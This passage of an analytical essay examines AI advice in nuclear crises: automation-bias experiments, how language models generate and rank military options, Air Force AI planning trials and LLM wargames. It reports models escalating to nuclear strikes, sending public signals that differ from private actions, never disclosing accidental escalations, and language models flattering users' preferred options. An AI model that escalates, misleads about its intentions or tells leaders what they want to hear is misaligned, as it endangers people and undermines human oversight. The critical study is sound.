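The figures probably don't support that conclusion. They are also shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, so if the AI was right in half of those rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice nearly 90% of the times they received it. But cadets who could identify 77% of the practice aircraft must often have given the right answer before the AI recommended it, so they had no reason to change it. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence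 in one's own first answer.

By a rough estimate, participants in the nine-country study kept their answers in a little over half of the cases where advice contradicted them. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it would have contradicted them about half the time, whatever they answered, and they changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice. The estimate assumes that nobody abandoned an answer the adviser had supported. It covers both good and bad advice, from humans as well as AI.

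Whether holding firm is a mistake depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose an official judges 70% of situations correctly, an AI judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Over 100 situations, an official who always rejects the AI's advice will make, on average, 27 errors that following the AI would have avoided. One who always accepts it will make only 7 that their own judgment would have avoided. If the AI is right just 60% of the time, always rejecting its advice leads to 18 avoidable errors and always accepting it leads to 28, so the official does better to ignore it.

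In the aircraft experiments the AI's advice was right about half the time, so the cadets were correct to rely mostly on themselves. They might have done worse than the civilians if the AI had been excellent. Stubborn people have an advantage when advice is this unreliable, so the experiments don't show whether participants would recognise an adviser worth following.

In a nuclear crisis, a leader who wrongly follows advice to strike may start a nuclear war, while one who wrongly waits can still retaliate from submarines. Attacks are so rare that most warnings will be false. A leader could therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence from an AI that urges a strike than from one that urges patience. An experimenter who counted only rejected advice would record some of that caution as algorithm aversion.

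### When AI does more than advise

For *Bolts from the blue*, Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals to compare crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with AI that had the authority to decide. According to the university's Wilder School, where he teaches, people who had AI as an aid behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. The school gives no figures for the size of these effects.

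AI may do harm even when it only advises. In the launch experiment the AI had no authority to act, and more people still launched. Normal-looking behavior doesn't show that the advice was harmless, because people who followed an AI's wrong assessment without noticing would also appear to be behaving normally.

Whyte got a similar result when the AI belonged to the attacker. In his simulation, nearly 700 homeland security and emergency management workers from the United States and three European countries had to deal with a foreign government interfering in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI tools, and some learned that an AI was directing the whole operation. The VCU Wilder School reports that the last group was more likely to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence.

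A few participants, who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession, instead took risks and made decisions that contradicted their training. Experience and education influenced how professionals responded to hackers with AI tools, but made no difference when an AI directed the attack. This is a reason for caution about the West Point result, since training that helps with a familiar task may not help with a threat that is completely new to them.

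The election experiment suggests that a report of an AI-led attack could slow some officials down and make others reckless, whoever delivers it. It doesn't measure trust in an AI adviser. Asking for more intelligence would be sensible in a cyber crisis that lasts for days, but in a missile alarm it could use up the few minutes available.

American officers also say they trust AI more when people keep some control over it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it. The survey software randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher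 estimate each feature's effect on trust separately.

On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers rated the most precise systems 0.70 on average and the least precise 0.59. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes, and more when it was under international regulation.

All of these averages are above the midpoint, so the officers leaned slightly towards trust. Yet Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had described service members as doubtful about working with AI. It is hard to say which attitude would prevail in a crisis, because the officers rated battlefield systems on land, in the air or in space. Lushenko interprets their answers as evidence about strategic decisions, but nobody in the survey had to accept or reject advice. Stated attitudes towards AI may also predict behaviour poorly. At West Point, participants'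 attitudes made no detectable difference to whether they followed wrong advice.

### Time pressure and visible errors

The launch and aircraft experiments gave quite different error rates, even when participants had evidence that the AI was wrong. The aircraft rates in the table are the model's estimates for rounds with wrong advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Time per decision | Evidence against the AI | Followed wrong advice |
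|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch warning, AI right four times | 35, mostly without expertise | 105 seconds | 25 indicators | 31.4% (8.8% launched without AI) |
| Launch warning, AI wrong once | 44, mostly without expertise | 105 seconds | 25 indicators | 9.1% |
| Aircraft, easier rounds | 236 cadets | 7 to 10 seconds | Shape of wings and tail | 8.3% |
| Aircraft, easier rounds | 702 young civilians | 7 to 10 seconds | Shape of wings and tail | 18.2% |

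The highest rate occurred in the experiment with the most time, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that people in the launch experiment had watched the AI succeed four times, while people in the aircraft experiments had only a sentence about how well tested it was. The order of events probably mattered too. People in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and many people are reluctant to change an answer. In the launch experiment, the AI's assessment came with the evidence, so it could influence how people interpreted the indicators.

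The aircraft errors were also easier to see because a person could check the tail against the picture in the guide, whereas nobody can look up how much a near-silence in communications should add to the chance of war.

In the harder aircraft rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the three identifying features. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error counts because participants could not tell from the picture whether the advice was right. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also changed the time limit, so it is impossible to tell whether the hidden features or the time limit made people more willing to defer.

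A leader who hears an AI's assessment of an enemy's intentions is more like a participant in the harder rounds. The published error rates therefore apply to the most favourable case, in which a careful person could have caught every mistake.

The aircraft experiments also could not measure the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. That kind of failure may have contributed to the strike in Minab.

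### What carries over to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn point out that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, not White House officials. They chose the task partly because they expected the public to do it about as well as such junior personnel. A president judging an AI's warning has a different task, so the percentages in these experiments are little help in estimating how often a president would get it wrong.

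Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. With so much at stake, a leader might examine the evidence more carefully than someone filling in a survey and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But a real crisis would also be more stressful and involve far more than 25 indicators, and the officers who advise the leader may have used the AI for years without seeing it fail.

Leaders' trust, like the cadets', probably depends on what they believe about an adviser's record. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. A president who has never used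 a system would depend on similar claims from officials, and the testing might have covered only routine intelligence reports.

Leaders also have advisers, whereas participants in the launch and aircraft experiments decided alone. A sceptical adviser could make a president reconsider. But Lushenko cites research in which people's trust in AI depended partly on watching others use it, and he expects this social pressure to be strong in the military. If the defence secretary and the generals all rely on the same system, a president might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Lushenko also cites studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, so keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a better decision.

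Sometimes the leader may not know that the advice came from a machine. An official who believes a colleague wrote a document like the mistaken report on the Chinese ship has no reason to read it with whatever scepticism they have learned to apply to AI.

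## Whether AI widens or narrows the options leaders consider

The launch experiment limited participants to two options, striking or waiting. Leaders in a longer crisis also have to work out what their options are, and they cannot choose one that nobody raises. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy's advisers took four days to get from the idea of an air strike on Cuba to a naval blockade. Kennedy's secret tapes of some meetings and officials' notes from others show how the list of options changed without help from a machine.

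### How the blockade got onto the list in 1962

Kennedy's advisers first met at 11:45 a.m. on 16 October. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw two broad alternatives. The United States could launch a quick air strike, or it could build up pressure more slowly by alerting its allies, warning Khrushchev and approaching Fidel Castro privately. According to the transcript from the JFK Library (1996), General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, mentioned a blockade, but only as a way to keep out new missiles once bombers had destroyed the existing ones. Naftali and Zelikow note in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that the meeting ended with an understanding that the Pentagon would analyse a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled an early feeling that an air strike "could be the only course".

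That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, set out a diplomatic approach, several sizes of air strike and a course in between that "we haven't discussed". Under this middle course, the United States would watch Cuba openly, blockade further offensive weapons and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba attacked. He immediately added that it had major defects, according to the transcript in JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996). The blockade, which Kennedy eventually chose, came up as an alternative to a strike about seven hours after the first meeting began.

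By the evening of 18 October, most of the advisers seemed to have settled on a blockade. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, reopened the question the next morning after a sleepless night, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He argued for an air strike because a blockade would not remove the missiles. Taylor and several others agreed with him. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, answered that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor and that the Soviets needed some room to pull back.

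Rusk thought the group owed the president fully developed alternatives, so the advisers split into two teams, one for each plan. They then spent about two hours criticizing the blockade plan and a little over half an hour criticizing the air strike. Some criticisms led to changes. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, pointed out that the Soviet government would need 24 hours between the announcement and the start of the blockade to instruct its ships' captains.

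The discussion also changed how participants saw the relationship between the two options. In the morning, Taylor had said that choosing a blockade meant abandoning the air strike. By late afternoon, McNamara and others said that a strike could follow if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy noticed the shift and firmly supported trying a blockade first.

President Kennedy considered both plans, a strike and a blockade, on 20 October. McNamara warned him that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the military to be ready within three days to strike only the missiles.

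This process was less decisive than it can appear. History News Network argues that Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October to reveal his decision for a blockade, not to consult them. If so, the two teams did more to improve the plan than to choose it. The sources also conflict about who was on which team. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* puts Robert Kennedy on the team favouring attack, but the fuller record of the meeting lists him with neither team.

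Even on that reading, the extra days let the advisers turn two rival options into a sequence. Bundy lost the argument, but his dissent was useful because it forced the others to work out what they would do if the blockade failed.

### How a language model makes a list

A language model writes a list of options one fragment of text at a time, each time picking from the likely continuations of the prompt and everything it has written so far. A request for "military options" will therefore mostly produce strikes, blockades and deployments, and may never produce a diplomatic option such as a private message to Castro. The options already on the list also influence the next one, so after three kinds of air strike, a fourth is likely. Developers can set a model to pick unlikely continuations more often, but that produces more nonsense as well as more variety.

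Many systems then score the options against a stated objective and display the best few. Suppose analysts in 1962 had scored two options out of ten on each of two aims, removing the missiles and avoiding a wider war. An air strike gets 8 for the first aim and 2 for the second, while a blockade gets 4 and 7. If removing the missiles counts for 70% of the total, the strike scores higher, by 6.2 to 4.9. If the two aims count equally, the blockade scores higher, by 5.5 to 5.0. The leader may never see the weights. If the list contains four versions of the strike, each scoring about 6.2 under the first weighting, a screen that displays the top three will leave out the blockade.

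The US Air Force has tested software with a similar structure in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an article by Henley for the service's public affairs office, reports that one set of tools recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third built full courses of action around the ranked pairs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, wants to give commanders the best possible "menu of decisions". Such a menu makes sense in a battle, but because it starts from a target, it has no obvious place for leaving the target alone while diplomats talk. The same design would therefore be a poor fit for a crisis like the one over Cuba.

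### Anchors, near-duplicates and missing options

One way a list of options from an AI can narrow a leader's thinking is anchoring, in which people judge everything by what they saw first and adjust too little. A leader who sees "limited air strike" at the top of the list may treat it as the default and ask only whether anything else is clearly better.

Near-duplicates are another. A long list can look thorough while repeating the same idea, as McNamara's did when he went from hitting three missile sites to hitting the sites plus the fighter planes, then the nuclear storage, then the airfields. One way to measure this is to sort the options by kind of action and calculate the exponential of the entropy. If *p* is the share of the list that belongs to each kind, the formula is:

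exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

If a list of ten options contains eight air strikes, one blockade and one diplomatic approach, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64, and its exponential is about 1.9. The list contains three kinds of action, but it is only as varied as a list split evenly among about 1.9 kinds.

| Options on the list | Equivalent number of kinds |
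|---|---|
| Ten air strikes | 1.0 |
| Eight strikes, one blockade, one diplomatic approach | 1.9 |
| The same list with ten more strikes | 1.5 |
| Seven strikes, one blockade, one diplomatic approach, one appeal to the UN | 2.6 |
| One strike, one blockade, one diplomatic approach | 3.0 |

By this measure, three options from a human staff can be more varied than twenty from a machine. But the result depends on how an analyst categorizes the options. If the eight strikes are counted as four limited ones and four large ones, the second list scores 3.3 instead of 1.9. The measure also doesn't assess whether the options are good or show which kinds of action are missing from the list.

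In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes how AI can leave a commander unaware of other options. In his example, a pilot is running low on fuel and an AI highlights a single building, so the commander approves a target instead of choosing one. Talbert argues that this differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the other plausible targets, rather than seeing them and giving too much weight to the AI's recommendation.

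Talbert's distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because automation bias also includes overlooking something because a machine didn't show it. A commander who forgets that waiting is an option because the screen doesn't list it is making much the same mistake. But Talbert is right that the remedy differs. Training officers to doubt the machine may help them reject a bad option, but it won't supply a missing one.

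His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He relies on contested reports about Israel's Lavender and on a training exercise in which an AI stopped prioritising the camera feed that showed a man leaving a hotel in a simple disguise. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage. Human staffs filter options too. Taylor first suggested using a blockade in a way that would have hidden its value as an alternative to bombing. But a president can at least ask a general what he left out, whereas software may have discarded an option without recording it.

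### What the Air Force trials measured

In 2025 the Air Force tested AI tools in a series of experiments called DASH. The second, held that summer, covered the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools, and then crews using the tools competed against crews working without them.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three options in about 16 minutes while software produced ten in about eight seconds, which it calculates as 400 times as many options per minute. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) claims 30 times as many options as human-only teams, but doesn't explain how they were counted. It also says that two companies' tools each produced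 more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At roughly 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent one minute checking each would need about five hours for a single problem.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the programme, told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a heat-seeking weapon that the software proposed without allowing for cloud. A mistake like that is easy to miss in a plan that otherwise looks competent. The Department of War says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

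In the third experiment, in September, military personnel and AI tools produced complete courses of action for tasks such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. The American, Canadian and British personnel typically took around 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

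That comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical people, whom the organisers had deliberately given unfamiliar problems and put under stress. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data and reworded the text so that its system could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

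The gap is still large enough to matter. If each option independently has a 48% chance of being valid, a team that produces three has a 14% chance of having no valid option. A commander with ten options from the best tool could expect nine or ten to be valid.

The published results don't show how different the options were from one another. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. An air planner may value those choices, but a president deciding whether to bomb at all would count them as one option. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's outputs 80% solutions and a good foundation. Improving a plan that is mostly right saves time, but it could also lead to anchoring, because a team busy improving one plan is less likely to look for a different one. The trials did not test whether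 this happened.

### Experiments on ideas

Researchers have studied variety more directly in peaceful tasks. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more like one another. In another 2024 experiment, Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch designs after seeing an example. Those with an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example and produced fewer and less varied ideas than those without one.

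The two results suggest different problems for a government. If each agency asks a similar model for options, each may produce a better paper than it would have written alone, but the president may receive several similar papers. The problem in the design experiment is closer to anchoring, since the AI did not stop people from fixating on the first thing they saw. Neither task involved an opponent or a deadline of minutes, so the effects would probably differ in size in a crisis.

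### The case for widening

Staff under pressure also forget things, and an AI system could remind them. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using an assistant to check that leaders have considered every major alternative, which might stop them fixating on whichever came first. If Kennedy's advisers could have asked a modern model on the first morning for five ways to get the missiles out of Cuba without bombing, it would very probably have included a blockade. It might also have proposed trading them for the American missiles in Turkey. McNamara told colleagues on 19 October that the United States would have to give up at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey later, but not as an opening move, and he eventually agreed in secret to remove them. Replaying the 1962 crisis would not be a fair test of a model, and neither would replaying Petrov's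 alarm.

An AI can also raise unpopular options because it has no career to protect. On 20 October, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to offer to withdraw the missiles from Turkey and give up the American base at Guantánamo. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base, which a junior official might not have dared to suggest. But language models tend to agree with their users, so a president who asks whether a strike is the best option may be told that it is, unless someone has instructed the model to argue the other side. A printed objection is also easier to ignore than one made in person by someone as close to the president as his brother Robert Kennedy.

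### When generated scenarios change what seems likely

An AI system that predicts an adversary's next moves can affect which options leaders consider even if it lists none, because its scenarios change how dangerous each option looks. Analysts have traditionally kept forecasting separate from scenario writing, in which they imagine unlikely events so that a government will be less surprised if they happen. Generative AI can do both at once, putting a percentage next to a vivid account of missiles in flight. One argument about nuclear crises is that leaders will start to treat the imagined events as predictions.

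If a planning system keeps generating a Chinese nuclear response to American ships in the Taiwan Strait, planners who have seen it fifty times may come to regard it as normal, although they have learned only what the system tends to write. The number of scenarios that end in nuclear war does not show how likely nuclear war is, especially if someone asked for dangerous scenarios. Strategists have also written far more about escalation than about crises that subsided, which may skew the output of a model trained on their work.

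Adding detail to a scenario can further narrow the options leaders consider. For example, a scenario might describe a convoy moving at night, then commanders dispersing their launchers, then a demonstration shot. Each added step makes the story more convincing, even though it also makes it less likely. An ambiguous convoy may then be labelled "hostile", and waiting for the annual exercise to finish may begin to look reckless.

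Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely, which gives the argument some support. But the case for it in nuclear crises relies on invented examples, and nobody has measured how such scenarios affect leaders. They could also discourage a strike. Fear of escalation was one of the main reasons McNamara and Rusk opposed an air strike on Cuba in 1962. A scenario makes waiting look dangerous if it begins with an enemy attack, but makes striking look dangerous if it begins with the leader's own strike. A leader who sees only one of these scenarios may rule out options without discussing them.

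### Remedies and how much testing they have had

Leaders could write down their own options before looking at the AI's. The aircraft experiments also had people answer first, but they can't show that this order helps because no comparison group saw the advice first. Brainstorming experiments provide better support, generally finding that people who think separately and then pool their ideas produce more of them than the same number of people talking together. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI option lists and officials in a crisis. A leader who has already written "air strike" may, however, feel committed to it.

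Talbert proposes hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and making it as easy to question a target as to approve it. He would also have one person find the target and another authorise the strike, after stating the reason in a sentence. These measures might reduce anchoring, but they do little about missing options. To address those, he wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets. He reports no tests of any of these measures, and he expects people under pressure to find ways around them. A system could also meet the requirement by showing near-duplicates, or an alternative so bad that nobody would choose it.

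Some research has tested whether better prompts make a language model's ideas more varied. In a 2024 study of ideas for new consumer products, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch found that a model's ideas were usually less varied than those of groups of people. A prompt that made the model work in steps, including one to make its ideas bolder and more distinct, closed most of the gap. A crisis staff could similarly ask first for kinds of action and then for options within each kind, or repeat the same request under several objectives. Bad ideas do less harm in product design than in a crisis, though, and the extra variety may include more options that don't work.

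Of these remedies, only the 1962 method of writing rival plans and then swapping them is known to have been used in a nuclear crisis, and only in that one case. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists the officials' separate papers on a limited strike and on a blockade. Software could draft such papers in minutes, which might leave more time for criticism, which took Kennedy's advisers most of an afternoon. A president responding to a missile warning would not have that much time and would have to choose from options that planners had written years before. Any search for missing options would have to happen while the planners were still writing.

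## Simulations in which language models play national leaders

Real crises with AI advisers are hard to observe, so researchers have studied simulations, which are easier to set up, in which a language model plays a national leader. A program describes a crisis, the model decides what its country does, and another model often plays the enemy. Some of these games have led to frightening headlines about nuclear war. But playing a leader is a different task from advising one, and the results depend heavily on each game's rules.

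### The first studies

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of a language model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models Rivera's team tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear use. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback to give answers people prefer. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," quoted in Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. A government would be unlikely to use a model that lacked this training.

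*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different choices when the scenario changed. In a George Mason University game in December 2023, by contrast, the human team escalated more than the AI, but one game can't establish whether humans or AI are more aggressive in general.

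CSIS instead gave seven models 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and had them choose from fixed responses. Elbaum and Panter report that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. The advice a government gets could therefore depend a good deal on which model it buys and which country it tells the model to represent.

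### Payne's nuclear crisis games

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much more elaborate simulation at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The models led two invented superpowers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear warheads, and Beta had the larger army.

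On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then sent a public signal of what it intended to do and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

The models picked their actions from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each action but not the value Payne had given it. All-out conventional war was worth 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the side that escalated further, by choosing the action with the higher value, generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game.

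Payne also inserted accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

The models made nuclear threats readily, but opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

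The models' forecasts were fairly good on average, but the worst errors came at dangerous moments. Depending on the model, between 6% and 11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive on the turn when GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide preparations for a real attack, but still forecast only another threat.

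### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, lasting up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The table leaves out a model's wins against a copy of itself. The average action uses Payne's hidden values.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
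| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Claude's win rate fell from 100% without deadlines to 33% with them, mostly because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude was about as aggressive in both settings, and three of its four losses were to GPT-5.2.

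Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with so few games. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all four of Claude's losses came in games with deadlines, and about the same chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins did. The two results aren't independent, however, because the models played six of the games against each other.

It's harder to say that the deadlines were responsible because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about keeping allies and a rising power challenging an established one. One of the deadline scenarios warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another told them that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalated in these scenarios may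 have been following its instructions rather than reacting to the deadline.

The scenario about a race for rare minerals is better evidence, because its prompt doesn't recommend nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. But under this prompt the winner would also take everything, so the deadline was not the only pressure.

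A deadline of this kind also differs from the time pressure in a missile alarm. The models had as long to think on the last turn as on the first, so the games provide little evidence about how a model would perform if it had only minutes to advise. The last turn was different because no turn followed it, and a model that launched a nuclear strike then never had to face retaliation or rule the country afterwards. The closest real equivalent is an ultimatum, though a leader who lets one expire still has to deal with the consequences.

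### What the 95% and the 86% measure

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games in Payne's study. Payne, however, reports that at least one side signalled in every game and that both sides did in 95%. Both accounts say that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games, which is 20 out of 21.

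That second figure may be slightly too high. Payne counts any action worth 450 or more as tactical use, but two of the actions above that line, worth 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack without anyone having crossed the nuclear threshold. Even if these occurred in three separate games with no later nuclear strike, somebody used a nuclear weapon in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

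The 86% is the share of games with an accident, meaning that Payne's program raised an action above the level that a model had chosen. This happened in 18 of the 21 games. A side that takes 20 nuclear-level actions, each with a 10% chance of an accident, has an 88% chance of at least one accident. The figure therefore depends on the simulation's settings and on how often the models took nuclear-level actions, and is not evidence of how often a real AI system would escalate by accident. Some of the confusion may come from the paper, which also gives 86% as the share of Claude's games in which the model reached 450 or more.

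Accidents generated by the program caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which an enemy strike was imminent.

Payne prompted the models to consider telling the other side when an escalation was accidental. None of them did so, though a human adviser in a real crisis might suggest it. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

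### Games with other instructions and other rules

Elbaum and Panter showed that users without technical skill can make a model much less aggressive. They repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. In a separate test at the normal temperature, telling each country's model to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. A more neutral instruction to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

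When the model had to think about de-escalation first, countries still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly than in the ordinary simulations. They took no nuclear actions, compared with about six in total across the ten ordinary simulations. There were only ten simulations of each kind, all with one model.

If fewer than 50 words can make a model this much calmer, other words could presumably make it more aggressive. It is also unclear whether the calmer choices were better, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives. A country that always gave way would have scored very well. Making a model reflect doesn't reliably restrain it either. Payne's models had to assess the risk of miscalculation before every move and still escalated.

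League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same aggression in their own games at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

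*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most crises ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Under Payne's rules, by contrast, every game had a declared winner, even when neither side had won outright.

None of these games shows what people would have done in the same position, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of students. The models played four policy simulations that the students had already played, on subjects such as Taiwan, Greenland and the Middle East. In each round, every player chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% of the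 time in the second round of the three simulations that had one.

The lists had three to six options, so a model that chose at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students about that often. The students were not experts, and two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models were wrong.

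Models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round. Claude and Gemini increased the severity of their choices most, while ChatGPT stayed comparatively steady. Yet the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A leader who judged such recommendations by their tone could easily miss that they were becoming more forceful.

### Why the models escalate

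Panda and Reddie think models learned to escalate from what people have written about nuclear war. The classic works of nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, and officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

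This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer it as their judgement as nuclear strategists and report no test of it. It also doesn't by itself explain why models that were presumably trained on many of the same books behave so differently, or why League and Dawson's players avoided war in two versions of the game.

Payne suggests that human feedback, given after GPT-5.2's initial training on text, taught the model restraint, and that it loses this restraint when defeat looks certain. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, saying that it explains how feedback makes models escalate. Rivera's results fit Payne's version, since the one model without feedback training escalated the most. But Payne can't inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, so he can't rule out other differences between the models.

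League and Dawson suspect that the game's objective led the models to escalate. Payne's transcripts offer some support for this. In one game, Claude cited its role as the aggressor and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not return, and concluded, "I must press my advantage decisively now." The scoring also favored escalation, because escalating gained territory. A person who wanted to win under those rules might well have escalated too.

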